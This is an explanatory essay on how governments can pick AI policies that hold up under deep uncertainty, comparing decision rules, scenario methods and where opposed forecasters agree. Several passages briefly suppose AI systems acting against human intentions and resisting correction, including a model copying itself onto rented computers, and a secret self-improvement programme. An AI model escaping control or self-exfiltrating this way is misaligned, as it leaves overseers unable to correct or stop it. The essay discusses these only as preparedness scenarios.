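# Which Government Policies on Advanced AI Hold Up Under Deep Uncertainty

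## What does it mean for a policy on advanced AI to be robust?

Governments are making decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while experts disagree about when it will arrive, what it will be able to do and how dangerous it will be. These decisions include how much to spend on research into making AI safe and whether a company needs permission before it releases a powerful system. A policy is robust if it does acceptably well in a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them. The opposite of a robust policy is a bet, which works well only if a particular view of the future is right.

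The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He thought people worried about AI would be unsure about a great deal, including whether a given effort to help would do good or harm. He therefore advised them to prefer problems whose solution looks robustly positive, meaning good across a wide range of scenarios (internally consistent descriptions of possible futures). His leading candidates were strategic analysis and building up capable people and institutions. Little of this advice was specific to governments.

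In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort public policies by how much they depend on a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND study, and the researchers directed and checked it. They judge government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, the tracking of capability trends and forums for international coordination worth funding whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They put aggressive near-term safety requirements in another group, because these make sense only if transformative AI is coming soon.

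### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A house insurer faces ordinary risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn next year, but it can set premiums using records of many past fires. A government has no comparable records for the arrival of transformative AI.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the usual definition of the harder case. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

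1. which models describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
2. which probabilities to put on the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current guide to the field, keeps almost the same wording. It contrasts the approach with "predict-then-act" methods, in which an analyst settles on a forecast and then finds the best policy for it.

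AI policy has all three problems. Experts disagree about the model. Some think more computing power and data will get current methods to human-level AI, and others think this needs a new kind of system. People who share a model still disagree about the numbers in it. Sarma and colleagues point out that in one influential family of models, which compares AI training with estimates of the brain's computing power, modest changes to the inputs can move the predicted date by decades. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still weigh security against innovation differently.

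The second item on the list attracts the most argument. A commenter on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that someone who knows nothing about *n* outcomes can give each a probability of 1/*n* and calculate expected value. That is possible, but the answer depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If the possibilities are "human-level AI before 2035" and "later", each gets a probability of one half. If the analyst splits "later" into "2035 to 2050" and "after 2050", the probability of human-level AI before 2035 drops to one third without any new evidence.

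Lempert and colleagues allow the use of probabilities, but recommend asking how far the assumed odds would have to shift to change the policy recommendation. If a small shift would change it, the recommendation depends on odds that nobody can defend. Assigning equal odds also doesn't address disagreement over values. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel quote an earlier policy analyst, Quade, who ranked random variation among an analyst's smallest concerns, well behind ignorance about the state of the world and about how people will behave.

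### What is uncertain, and which decisions depend on it

Timelines to transformative AI, which get most of the public attention, matter when choosing between measures that work quickly and measures that work slowly. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and rising through a government department as things that produce good results, but only after years. A government should put its effort elsewhere if it expects transformative AI in three years, but should not neglect these slower measures if it expects transformative AI in twenty.

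Researchers also disagree about how fast AI will progress once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe three camps. Some researchers expect gradual improvement, with each advance in public use before the next large one. Others expect a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company's laboratory before outsiders notice. A third camp expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress, so that a decade or more separates AI that can fully automate research from AI far beyond human ability. The speed of progress affects whether officials can watch products on the market and legislate when they see a problem. If progress speeds up inside laboratories, officials need access to developers' internal data and a response prepared in advance. Evidence of acceleration will be hard to interpret, because more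 automation of AI research might mean that progress is speeding up or only that developers need it to keep up the current pace.

The case for a policy depends partly on how hard it is to make advanced AI systems safe, in the sense that they reliably do what people intend. If ordinary engineering is enough, testing and liability law may be mostly sufficient, and delay would mainly postpone benefits. If safety methods stop working as systems become more capable, there is a much stronger case for requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they train or release it. The disputes that Sarma and colleagues use to explain timelines don't include this question, which is reasonable because it bears more on danger than on dates. A government therefore can't infer how dangerous AI will be from when it is expected to arrive, since AI that arrives early might be easy to control and AI that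 arrives late might not be.

The speed at which AI spreads through the economy is uncertain too. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, while electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools, yet believed that the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. Those tools are now well out of date, so the trial is better evidence that users' impressions are unreliable than of how today's AI affects productivity. This uncertainty matters for labour policy because governments must decide whether to wait for layoffs before expanding unemployment insurance and retraining. Sarma and colleagues would let observed job losses trigger the spending but build the programmes beforehand, because the legislative and administrative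 work takes years.

Nobody knows which countries and companies will be ahead, either, and the answer affects both the case for export controls on advanced chips and how much restraint any one country can safely exercise. Ord points out that controls that slow China's access to chips may help if transformative AI comes soon. But if it comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

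Finally, AI may help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, and the balance may differ between computer security and biology. Governments have to choose between restricting access to the most capable models and getting them quickly to the people who protect hospitals, power grids and software. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation could cripple defensive uses of current tools. They also argue that governments need access to models before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.

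### How far apart the forecasts are

Three recent forecasts from different kinds of source show how much forecasters disagree about timelines. Each concerns either some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work, or a step towards it.

The latest of the three dates comes from an expert panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100 at all. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047. The standard for AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question is also indirect, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that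 it exists. There is some reason to think the experts' date is too late. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, finds the site's definition of AGI too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

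The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group reported in its next update that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

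So the central dates run from about 2028 to 2050. Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. A company could find AI programmers indispensable years before AI outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant. Even within one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains after allowing for definitions, and Ord gives an example. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave very different medians in answer to the same question about AI able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs.

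The spread within a single forecast may matter more to a government than the gap between forecasters, because even officials who trusted one forecaster completely would have to plan for very different dates. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. His median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, Ord reports, but his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord estimates that this implies a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

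### Three meanings of "robust"

People use "robust" in at least three senses, and a policy that is robust in one may not be in another.

In the strictest sense, a policy is robust if it turns out well whichever future comes. Lempert and colleagues describe how an analyst would test such a claim by having a computer search for a plausible future in which the policy fails. One such future is enough to refute the claim. This standard may be impossible to meet for AI, because in some futures every policy a government could adopt might end badly.

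In a weaker sense, a policy is robust if it never does much worse than the best available policy. The shortfall is called regret, and in a given future it equals the result of the best available policy minus the result of the policy chosen. A policy with small regret can still end in disaster, because if all the options would have failed equally, each has a regret of zero.

Finally, a policy can be called robust because it leaves later choices open. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Lempert and colleagues treat adaptability as the usual way to achieve robustness, not as its definition.

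Suppose a government could set up an institute to test AI models and publish the results, with no power to block a release. It could instead pass a licensing law that requires permission for each release, or do nothing new. The scores below are invented, and 100 is the best possible result.

| Policy | Score if AI advances slowly and causes little harm | Score if dangerous AI arrives within three years | Largest regret |
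|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Testing institute | 97 | 20 | 40 |
| Licensing law | 75 | 60 | 25 |

The institute keeps choices open. If AI stalls, the government can close it at little cost, and if AI becomes dangerous, legislators who want a licensing law will have trained staff ready to run it. But its regret is large in the dangerous future, where it scores 40 points less than the licensing law. The law has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, although it is harder to undo. None of the three turns out well in both futures.

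Formal decision rules address how a government should choose between such rows when nobody can supply the odds, though some people would reject the exercise and bet on the future they expect. Even without those rules, the institute's claim to robustness is fragile because its option value depends on having time to use the option. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to resolve before events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. If AI research speeds up inside laboratories, the institute's warning could come too late for a legislature to act on it.

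The other weak point is the score of 60 for the licensing law. Someone who doubts that licensing would prevent much harm might put it at 25, and then the institute's largest regret would fall from 40 to 5 even though the institute itself hadn't changed. Regret depends on what the alternatives would have achieved, so two people can agree on everything a policy would do and still disagree about whether it is robust.

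## How can a policy be tested against futures nobody can assign odds to?

The formal rules for choosing a policy without odds can give different answers from the same scores, as a slightly larger invented example shows.

A government has three options. It can wait, passing no new law until the evidence is clearer. It can start strict licensing now, which would require companies to get permission to train or release the most capable models. Or it can first build capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and legal powers it needs to judge AI developments and respond. The table shows each policy's score in three possible worlds, again out of 100. The scores for waiting already include whatever the government gains by learning more before it acts.

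| Policy | AI is fast and dangerous | AI is fast and manageable | AI is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Strict licensing now | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Build capacity first | 45 | 85 | 90 |

### Four decision rules

The most cautious rule is maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The decision-maker chooses the policy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 0 for waiting, 50 for licensing and 45 for capacity, so the government chooses licensing. Nothing else in the table affects the choice. Licensing's worst score is only 5 points above capacity's, but licensing scores 30 points lower than capacity if AI is fast and manageable and 40 points lower if AI is slow.

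Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given world is how far it falls short of the best score there, and the decision-maker chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Waiting falls 60 points short in the dangerous world and is the best policy in the other two. Licensing is best in the dangerous world but falls 35 and 50 points short in the others. Capacity falls short by 15, 5 and 10 points. The largest regrets are therefore 60 for waiting, 50 for licensing and 15 for capacity, so the government builds capacity, even though it isn't the best policy in any of the three worlds.

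An analyst can also set a minimum standard and count the futures in which each policy meets it. If the standard is a score of 50, licensing passes in all three worlds and the other policies pass in two. If it is 60, licensing passes only in the dangerous world. At 90, waiting passes in two worlds and capacity in one. The standard can also be a limit on regret. If the government accepts a regret of up to 20, capacity passes in all three worlds, waiting in two and licensing in one. Three worlds are too few for the count to be very informative. With thousands of futures it is more informative, but it depends on how the analyst sampled them.

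The last rule uses expected value, with a range of probabilities in place of a single estimate. Let *p* be the probability of the dangerous world, and suppose that the two safer worlds share the remaining probability equally. The expected scores are:

- waiting: 95 − 95*p*
- licensing: 52.5 + 7.5*p*
- capacity: 87.5 − 42.5*p*

Waiting is best when *p* is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Capacity is best from there to 70 percent, and licensing is best above that. An official who puts the dangerous world at 20 percent should therefore choose the same policy as one who puts it at 60, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. The thresholds change little if the remaining probability is split unequally between the safer worlds. The lower one stays between 10 and 18 percent and the upper one between 67 and 73.

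### Two ways to change the answer

Suppose the government could also halt development of the most capable models. A halt scores 100 in the dangerous world, 10 if AI is fast and manageable, and 5 if AI is slow. The best available score in the dangerous world rises from 60 to 100, so every other policy's regret there rises by 40.

| Policy | Largest regret without the halt | Largest regret with the halt |
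|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 100 |
| Strict licensing now | 50 | 50 |
| Build capacity first | 15 | 55 |
| Halt | not available | 95 |

With the halt added, minimax regret leads to licensing instead of capacity, even though the scores for those two policies are the same as before and the government doesn't choose the halt. This makes the rule awkward to use in politics, because a group that favoured licensing could get its way by adding an extreme proposal to the list of options. Maximin doesn't have this problem here, since the worst score for a halt is only 5.

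The score of 45 for capacity in the dangerous world is also uncertain, because capacity takes time to build. If dangerous AI arrives before the capacity is ready, the score might be 5. Capacity then never has the highest expected value. Waiting is best up to a probability of about 41 percent for the dangerous world, and licensing is best above that. Minimax regret leads to licensing too, because capacity's largest regret is now 55.

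With the equal split, capacity is not the best choice at any probability unless it scores at least about 11 in the dangerous world. Most of the argument for capacity therefore depends on whether it will be ready in time, which an analyst has to decide before applying any of the four rules.

### Robust Decision Making

In the 1990s, researchers at RAND began developing a method, later called Robust Decision Making, that focuses mainly on finding out when a policy fails. The people with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, the available policies, the uncertain factors outside their control, and how the policies and those factors combine to produce results. They don't have to agree on how likely anything is.

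Analysts then build these relationships into a computer model and run every policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy misses its goals. Statistical software can look for a short description, such as "demand grows quickly and the new technology stays expensive", that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The analysts and officials use that description to revise the policy, often by adding a measure that takes effect only if those conditions appear, and then run the test again.

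Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method in 2000 to compare four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They generated 1,611 futures, all of which had to reproduce the historical record from 1950 to 2000. Even so, projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Subsidies alone and doing nothing consistently did worse than the other two policies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. Robalino and Lempert then used a search algorithm to look for futures that would overturn this conclusion, using inputs they hadn't yet examined. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

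A similar analysis of the three AI policies would probably show that the capacity policy fails when dangerous systems arrive before the staff and legal powers are in place. With a good model, it might also show how many years of delay are too many. Officials could respond by hiring sooner, or by passing a licensing law now and having it take effect only if a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a rule into force or starts a review.

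A good model is harder to build for AI than for climate policy. Robalino and Lempert could throw out any simulated future that didn't match fifty years of economic history, but transformative AI has no history to match. A modeller would have to guess how much harm licensing prevents, for instance, and running the model a thousand times wouldn't make that guess more reliable. Varying the guess would at least show how much the recommendation depends on it.

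### Adaptive policy pathways

Adaptive policy pathways are a way of planning the order and timing of decisions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the approach with a plan for long-term water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where future climate, technology, politics and economic growth are uncertain.

The planner assumes that any measure may eventually stop being good enough. A dike of a given height protects a town until the river reaches a certain level. The planner first works out that level, which doesn't require a forecast, and then uses scenarios to see how soon or how late the river could reach it. The planner then maps the measures that could follow the dike and the ones that building it would rule out, often in a diagram like a metro map. The plan sets out what to do now, which options to keep open for later,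 and which signals should lead officials to switch.

In the AI example, a pathway could begin with capacity and switch to licensing when a trigger occurs. Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that plans based on long timelines need revision, and both are concrete enough to use as triggers. One is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the other is that they substantially automate more than half of AI research. A government would still have to decide how to respond to either one.

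The trigger also has to come early enough for the government to respond. If a licensing system takes two years to set up, a trigger that occurs one year before the danger is of little use. River levels are easy to measure and anyone can check them, but much of the best evidence about AI is held by companies that may not want to share it. Early signals are also less certain, so a government that acts early will sometimes respond to dangers that never arrive.

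Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before officials have complete information. They note that several prominent frameworks for governing AI provide for revision without specifying what information should prompt it. For example, it is unclear what evidence would lead the European Union to add a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems or remove one. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. Still, these frameworks lack the part of a pathway that specifies when officials should switch.

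### What researchers have done with these methods on AI

No published study seems to have tested AI policies with the whole process, which uses a computer model to simulate thousands of futures and then searches for the conditions under which a policy fails. Researchers have used parts of it, and most of the results come from human judgement.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making but doesn't carry it out, offering arguments and no simulations. The paper examines the safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed.

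The proposed remedy is a public registry of crisis scenarios. Each company or agency would file a plan for each scenario, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Mengesha's evidence comes from other fields. Nuclear safety and pandemic response both rely on arrangements made before an emergency. In laboratory games about climate change, players contribute much less to preventing a shared disaster when they don't know where its threshold lies. These comparisons make the registry plausible, but they don't show how well it would work for AI. Mengesha claims that an imperfect scheme adopted soon is better than a perfect one adopted later, but warns that companies might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. A simulation could estimate how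 common such empty plans would have to be before the registry did more harm than good by making everyone feel prepared.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply decision rules to AI, using their own ratings instead of a model. They collected 28 scenarios covering AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, concentration of power, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need in a crisis, such as the ability to contain a model that is already in use. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, they judged whether the capability would help, whether anything could replace it, what harm it might do to others, and whether a competent government could improvise it. They had time to rate only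 13 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most of the five rules Mengesha and colleagues tried. The order changed when they counted only capabilities effective enough to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then passed the test in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32 percent, the highest share. The researchers consider the specific rankings tentative, but suggest that if most rules still agree after a fuller study, governments could act before settling how much risk to accept.

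The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it first appears. All five count the scenarios in which a capability passes some set of tests, so they are all versions of the minimum-standard rule. None compares worst scores or regrets across whole policies, the comparisons that gave conflicting answers in the invented example.

Other researchers have used games played by people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games about possible AI futures over four years. At RAND, Girven and his team have run 52 two-hour exercises built around nine crises involving artificial general intelligence, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

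Players can make moves that no programmer would have thought to include. But each group plays through only one course of events, so it doesn't see what would have happened under a different policy. And 52 exercises can cover only a tiny share of the combinations a computer could run. Games are therefore more useful for discovering how a policy might fail than for estimating how widely it succeeds.

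### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them with evidence, may see no need for special methods. A government that is very unsure can start with probabilities spread widely over the possibilities, called a broad prior, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value.

On this view, people who refuse to state odds still act as though they had some. In the original example, assuming the safer worlds are equally likely, licensing has a higher expected value than capacity only if the dangerous world is more than 70 percent likely. Someone who chooses licensing by maximin but denies believing the dangerous world is that likely needs to explain why the worst case should get so much weight.

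The objection is stronger when a halt is an option, because minimax regret then selects licensing even though no set of probabilities for the three worlds gives licensing the highest expected score. A government could do better in all three worlds by drawing lots, with a 30 percent chance of a halt and a 70 percent chance of building capacity. Its expected scores would be 61.5, 62.5 and 64.5, compared with 60, 55 and 50 for licensing. No government would make policy by lottery, but the comparison shows how much expected value minimax regret can lose.

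Mengesha and colleagues leave their scenarios unweighted to avoid making predictions, but admit that the number of scenarios on each subject then determines its weight. If a collection has ten scenarios about cyberattacks and two about biological weapons, cyberattacks get five times the weight.

The Bayesian can also account for doubt about whether capacity will be ready in time. If the chance is even, capacity's score in the dangerous world averages 25, halfway between 5 and 45. Capacity is then the best option when the probability of the dangerous world is between about 23 and 50 percent.

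Defenders of robust methods reply that a prior has to belong to somebody, and a legislature doesn't have one. A minister's calculation won't persuade opponents who reject the minister's odds, and they can attack the forecast without discussing the policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that analysis done with the people affected can repair broken conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public. But a Bayesian could also show the minister's opponents the same thresholds of 14 and 70 percent, which is close to what robust analysts do in practice.

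An average can also hide the most useful finding. A minister who learns only that capacity is best between 23 and 50 percent won't know that the policy fails when hiring is slow, a problem the minister can address.

A prior also doesn't settle disagreements about values. Suppose one official thinks being unprepared in the dangerous world would be so terrible that waiting deserves a score of −1,000 there instead of 0. In the original example, the probability at which capacity becomes better than waiting then falls from about 14 percent to 0.7 percent. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could therefore choose opposite policies.

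The choice of method matters little when one policy is best at every probability from 14 to 70 percent and everyone's estimate falls inside that range. It matters more when estimates fall on both sides of a threshold where the best policy changes. Robust methods can locate the threshold, but Bayesians are right that an official choosing between waiting and building capacity near 14 percent still needs a view about the odds, or will act as though they had one. However, a Bayesian recommendation is no more trustworthy than its prior, and in AI policy people often disagree about the prior.

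### Futures that nobody listed

All of these methods test policies only against the futures that somebody thought to include. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the United Kingdom's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that officials used to determine what capabilities the government needed were about terrorism.

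Robust Decision Making also can't test a policy against a factor that the modeller left out, even if it simulates thousands of futures that vary every factor in the model. A broad prior doesn't help much either. A Bayesian can assign a 10 percent probability to "something else", but can't score how well a policy would do in an unspecified future, so there is nothing to multiply by that 10 percent.

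Mengesha and colleagues try to make the gaps easier to see. Before choosing scenarios about a danger, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and then looked for scenarios with every combination of answers. This should stop a collection from filling up with variations on whatever its authors worry about most. Their judgment still shapes the collection, because they chose the four dangers and the features. Their scenarios turned out to fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress, so a capability that mattered mainly in a slow world could rank low because few scenarios called for it.

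They also ask what a response would require, which is easier to answer than the question of what will go wrong. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers tonight, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and who could legally order the machines shut down? The power to shut them down might be just as necessary if criminals had stolen the model, or if it had escaped in a way nobody had imagined. If an official discovers that no agency has that power, the gap is worth fixing, and the official doesn't need to estimate how likely any of these events is to see that.

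## Which policies do people with opposed forecasts both support?

Governments can also look for robust policies without a computer model, by checking whether people who expect very different futures recommend the same measures. Some researchers have imagined several futures and judged how each policy would perform in all of them. In another case, people with opposed forecasts worked out together what they could all support.

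### Twenty options for Europe

In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, researchers at a European think tank looked for policies that would help Europe in each of five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** AI keeps improving but with diminishing returns, and models that anyone can download and modify become widespread.
- **Big AI:** Progress continues at its current pace, and a few companies control the best systems.
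- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete through AI and put speed ahead of safety.
- **Diplomacy:** A serious accident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps a pause in development.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own research and development, so each advance speeds up the next.

The Centre began with more than forty candidate policies, most of them from its earlier work. Seven staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire, and voted for their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that staff were confident in and voted for. Only half of the twenty are specific to AI. The others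 include changes to energy, tax and financial regulation.

Six options received the top rating for urgency, which means that delay would make them much less effective or close off later choices.

| Option | Political feasibility | Difficulty | Scenario where it matters least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify EU capital markets | Low | High | Plateau |
| Hire AI experts into government at near-industry pay | Medium | High | Plateau |
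| Create zones with fast permits for AI data centres | Medium | Medium | Plateau |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack | High | Medium | Plateau |
| Fund research on making models harder to misuse | Medium | High | Big AI |
| Fund basic research on AI safety | High | Low | Plateau |

Five of the six matter least if progress slows. The Centre still considers them worthwhile in that future, but someone confident that AI will plateau has less reason to treat them as urgent. The exception is research against misuse, which matters a great deal in Plateau, where downloadable models spread widely, and less in Big AI, where companies already restrict access.

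The Centre acknowledges that these ratings are based on expert judgement, not quantitative modelling. All seven scorers work for the organisation that wrote the scenarios. The Centre also used the same scenarios to help identify options and to test them. Policies devised with five futures in mind are likely to do well in those five, so a harder test would use futures that weren't used to find the policies. The scorers looked for cases where an option would be counterproductive, but none of the published verdicts describes one.

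Another weakness of the scoring is that the Centre's staff rated each option separately, although the options depend on one another. For example, the Centre's proposed international research institute for AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, needs the computing capacity that the new data-centre zones would provide. The Centre therefore warns governments against picking a few favourites from the list. It also concedes that its method doesn't capture how adopting one option changes the value of another, so a government that adopts only the institute can't rely on the institute's rating.

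### Which policies depend on the timeline

Sarma and colleagues used argument, not scoring, to choose the policies they consider worth funding on any timeline. They reason that government expertise, model testing, trend tracking and international forums should keep their value even if a new kind of AI replaces today's, because these can be used to assess whatever appears. They also recommend that governments continuously support AI research, computing infrastructure and the training of skilled people, because these programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart.

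Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Aggressive near-term safety requirements suit a short timeline, and waiting to see what happens to jobs before changing workforce policy suits a long one. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines when a model might have dangerous capabilities. They think a government caught unprepared would lose far more than one that built testing facilities too early.

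Sarma and colleagues also give the case against relying too heavily on this asymmetry. Anyone can defend one more precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, so the argument has no stopping point. The harm from excessive precaution is also harder to see, since nobody can count the projects that researchers never started. Sarma and colleagues therefore look for measures that are useful on either view, instead of trying to settle which error is worse.

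Their list is less secure if AI progress is very fast or stalls. They admit that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as the heads of some AI companies expect. They also assume that investment and progress will continue at some rate, and they don't examine a long period of stagnation in detail. In that case, they write, the discussion would shift from AI timelines to general innovation policy.

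Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft the study. This matters more than usual when judging whether sources agree, because a model trained on the field's writing may repeat the recommendations that are most popular there. The team found and corrected invented citations and overconfident claims in the drafts. They saw no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction, but they accepted that the models might share blind spots.

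### A joint article by two opposed camps

The most direct evidence comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article published in Asterisk in November 2025 by two groups whose widely read forecasts conflict. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Another computer scientist, Nicholas Carlini, brought the two groups together and wrote the article's first draft.

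Their forecasts are far apart. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

All of them nevertheless support research on alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. They agree that alignment is unsolved and should not be the only safeguard, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would leave alignment as the most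 important safeguard.

They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. *AI 2027* adds that handing over important decisions may make sense one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job.

Both camps want governments to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent audits of systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. The article doesn't specify what should happen if an auditor concludes that a system is dangerous.

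Both camps want governments to build the technical expertise to track AI and help evaluate models, especially where national security is involved. They also think AI spreading through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use AI against cyberattacks, but they don't want governments to force it into everything as fast as possible.

Finally, both camps want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI systems rapidly improve themselves. *AI 2027* predicts that automated AI research will cause very rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into obstacles such as a lack of real-world data, although they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems do start improving themselves. Both camps think secrecy would make oversight harder. Neither says what a government should do if it discovers such a programme.

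### Common ground on strategy

RAND researchers have looked for agreement at a more general level. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to coexist with AI while retaining meaningful agency, and a global security arrangement stable enough for competing powers to build that way of life.

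In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, an introduction for Chinese readers to the RAND paper of the same title, Yuan (2026) highlights an interest that the RAND researchers think the United States and China share. Neither country wants to end up unable to determine its own future. This gives the two governments a reason to talk, but they could still disagree about which policies to adopt. For example, an American official could think that restricting chip exports protects US self-determination, while a Chinese official could see the same restrictions as a threat to China's.

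Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is more specific and therefore easier to reject. It advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down. People who believe either goal is essential would probably accept the individual measures but not the strategy.

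### Which measures recur

The table compares the Centre's twenty options, the measures RAND's researchers recommend regardless of timeline, and the joint article. It leaves out the two RAND strategy papers, which mostly concern goals and priorities.

| Measure | Centre for Future Generations | Sarma and colleagues | Asterisk article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise and tracking of AI | Yes, very urgent | Yes | Yes |
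| Research on AI safety | Yes, very urgent | Yes, mainly by AI companies | Yes |
| Independent testing of models | Partly, through secure sites for outside audits | Yes | Yes |
| More information from developers | Yes, through a voluntary code | Partly, about the automation of AI research | Yes, as a requirement |
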